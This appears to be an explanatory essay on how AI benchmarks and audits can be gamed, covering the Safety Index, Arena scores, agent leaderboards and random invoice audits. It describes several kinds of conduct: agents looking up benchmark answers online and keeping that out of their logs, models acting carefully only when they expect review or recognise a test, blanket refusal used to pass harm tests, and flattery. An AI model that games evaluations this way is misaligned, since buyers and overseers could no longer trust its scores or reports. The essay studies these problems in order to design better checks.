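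*Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) presents the Safety Index, which combines five tests into a single score that buyers can compare across models. The first version, published on 1 December, covers only the most widely condemned harms, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Artificial Analysis plans to add deception and sycophancy in later versions.

### When a finer measure makes faking expensive

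A developer will fake good conduct if faking it is easier than the real thing, even accounting for the risk of exposure. A finer measure prevents this only if it makes faking hard or risky enough.

More precise scores alone can give developers more reason to use stylistic tricks. If an Arena score has a margin of error of ±10 points, a developer can't reliably detect the effect of a trick that adds 3 points. If the margin shrinks to ±2, the developer can see that the trick works and can expect a better rank for using it.

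Faster measurement can also make good scores easier to fake. Since July 2026, Arena has published AutoEval scores for models still awaiting human votes. The scores come from reward models based on millions of earlier votes, so they arrive sooner but cover little that those votes didn't. A developer with a similar reward model could test thousands of variants without waiting for votes.

Broader coverage may only change how models game the test. If a test penalizes harmful answers, the easiest way to pass is to refuse everything. The Safety Index prevents this by also scoring how often a model answers harmless requests of the same type. To do well on both, a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is most of what the buyer wanted. A model that recognized the test could still behave differently in ordinary use.

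Agents can also cheat on tests with a definite right answer. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) searched agents' logs and found that some had looked up the benchmark online instead of solving the task. Reading the logs makes this kind of cheating easier to detect, at least until agents learn to keep evidence of it out of the logs.

Faking good work is harder when the model can't tell which work will be checked and the examiner compares that work with a record the model didn't write. Suppose the invoice model that is careful only when it expects a review approves all 10,000 invoices it processes in a month, including 100 false ones. If the buyer then compares a random 5% of the invoices with the original orders, the chance that the sample includes none of the 100 false invoices is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

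To pass such audits reliably, the model would have to check almost every invoice, because any of them might be in the sample, so appearing careful would take as much work as being careful. The buyer pays for checking 500 invoices, which takes about 42 hours at five minutes each.

Tests of whether an app works can also be used in training. Arena had AI agents click through newly built apps as a user would, and trained a model using only the results as its reward. The model gained 50 Arena points. Building a working app is often the easiest way to earn a reward that depends on whether the app works, but a developer who knew which buttons the agents pressed could still neglect the others.

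A broad test would be more useful if good conduct in one situation predicted good conduct in others, because buyers could then learn something about behavior that wasn't tested. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behavior, and found that a single general factor explained much of the variation. This is encouraging, but the factor could partly reflect skill at recognizing tests, since a model with that skill would also score well on every kind of behavior.

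Random audits work for invoices because anyone can compare them with the original orders. If a model flatters a tenant who is angry at a landlord, an auditor has no such record to show whether the anger was justified.
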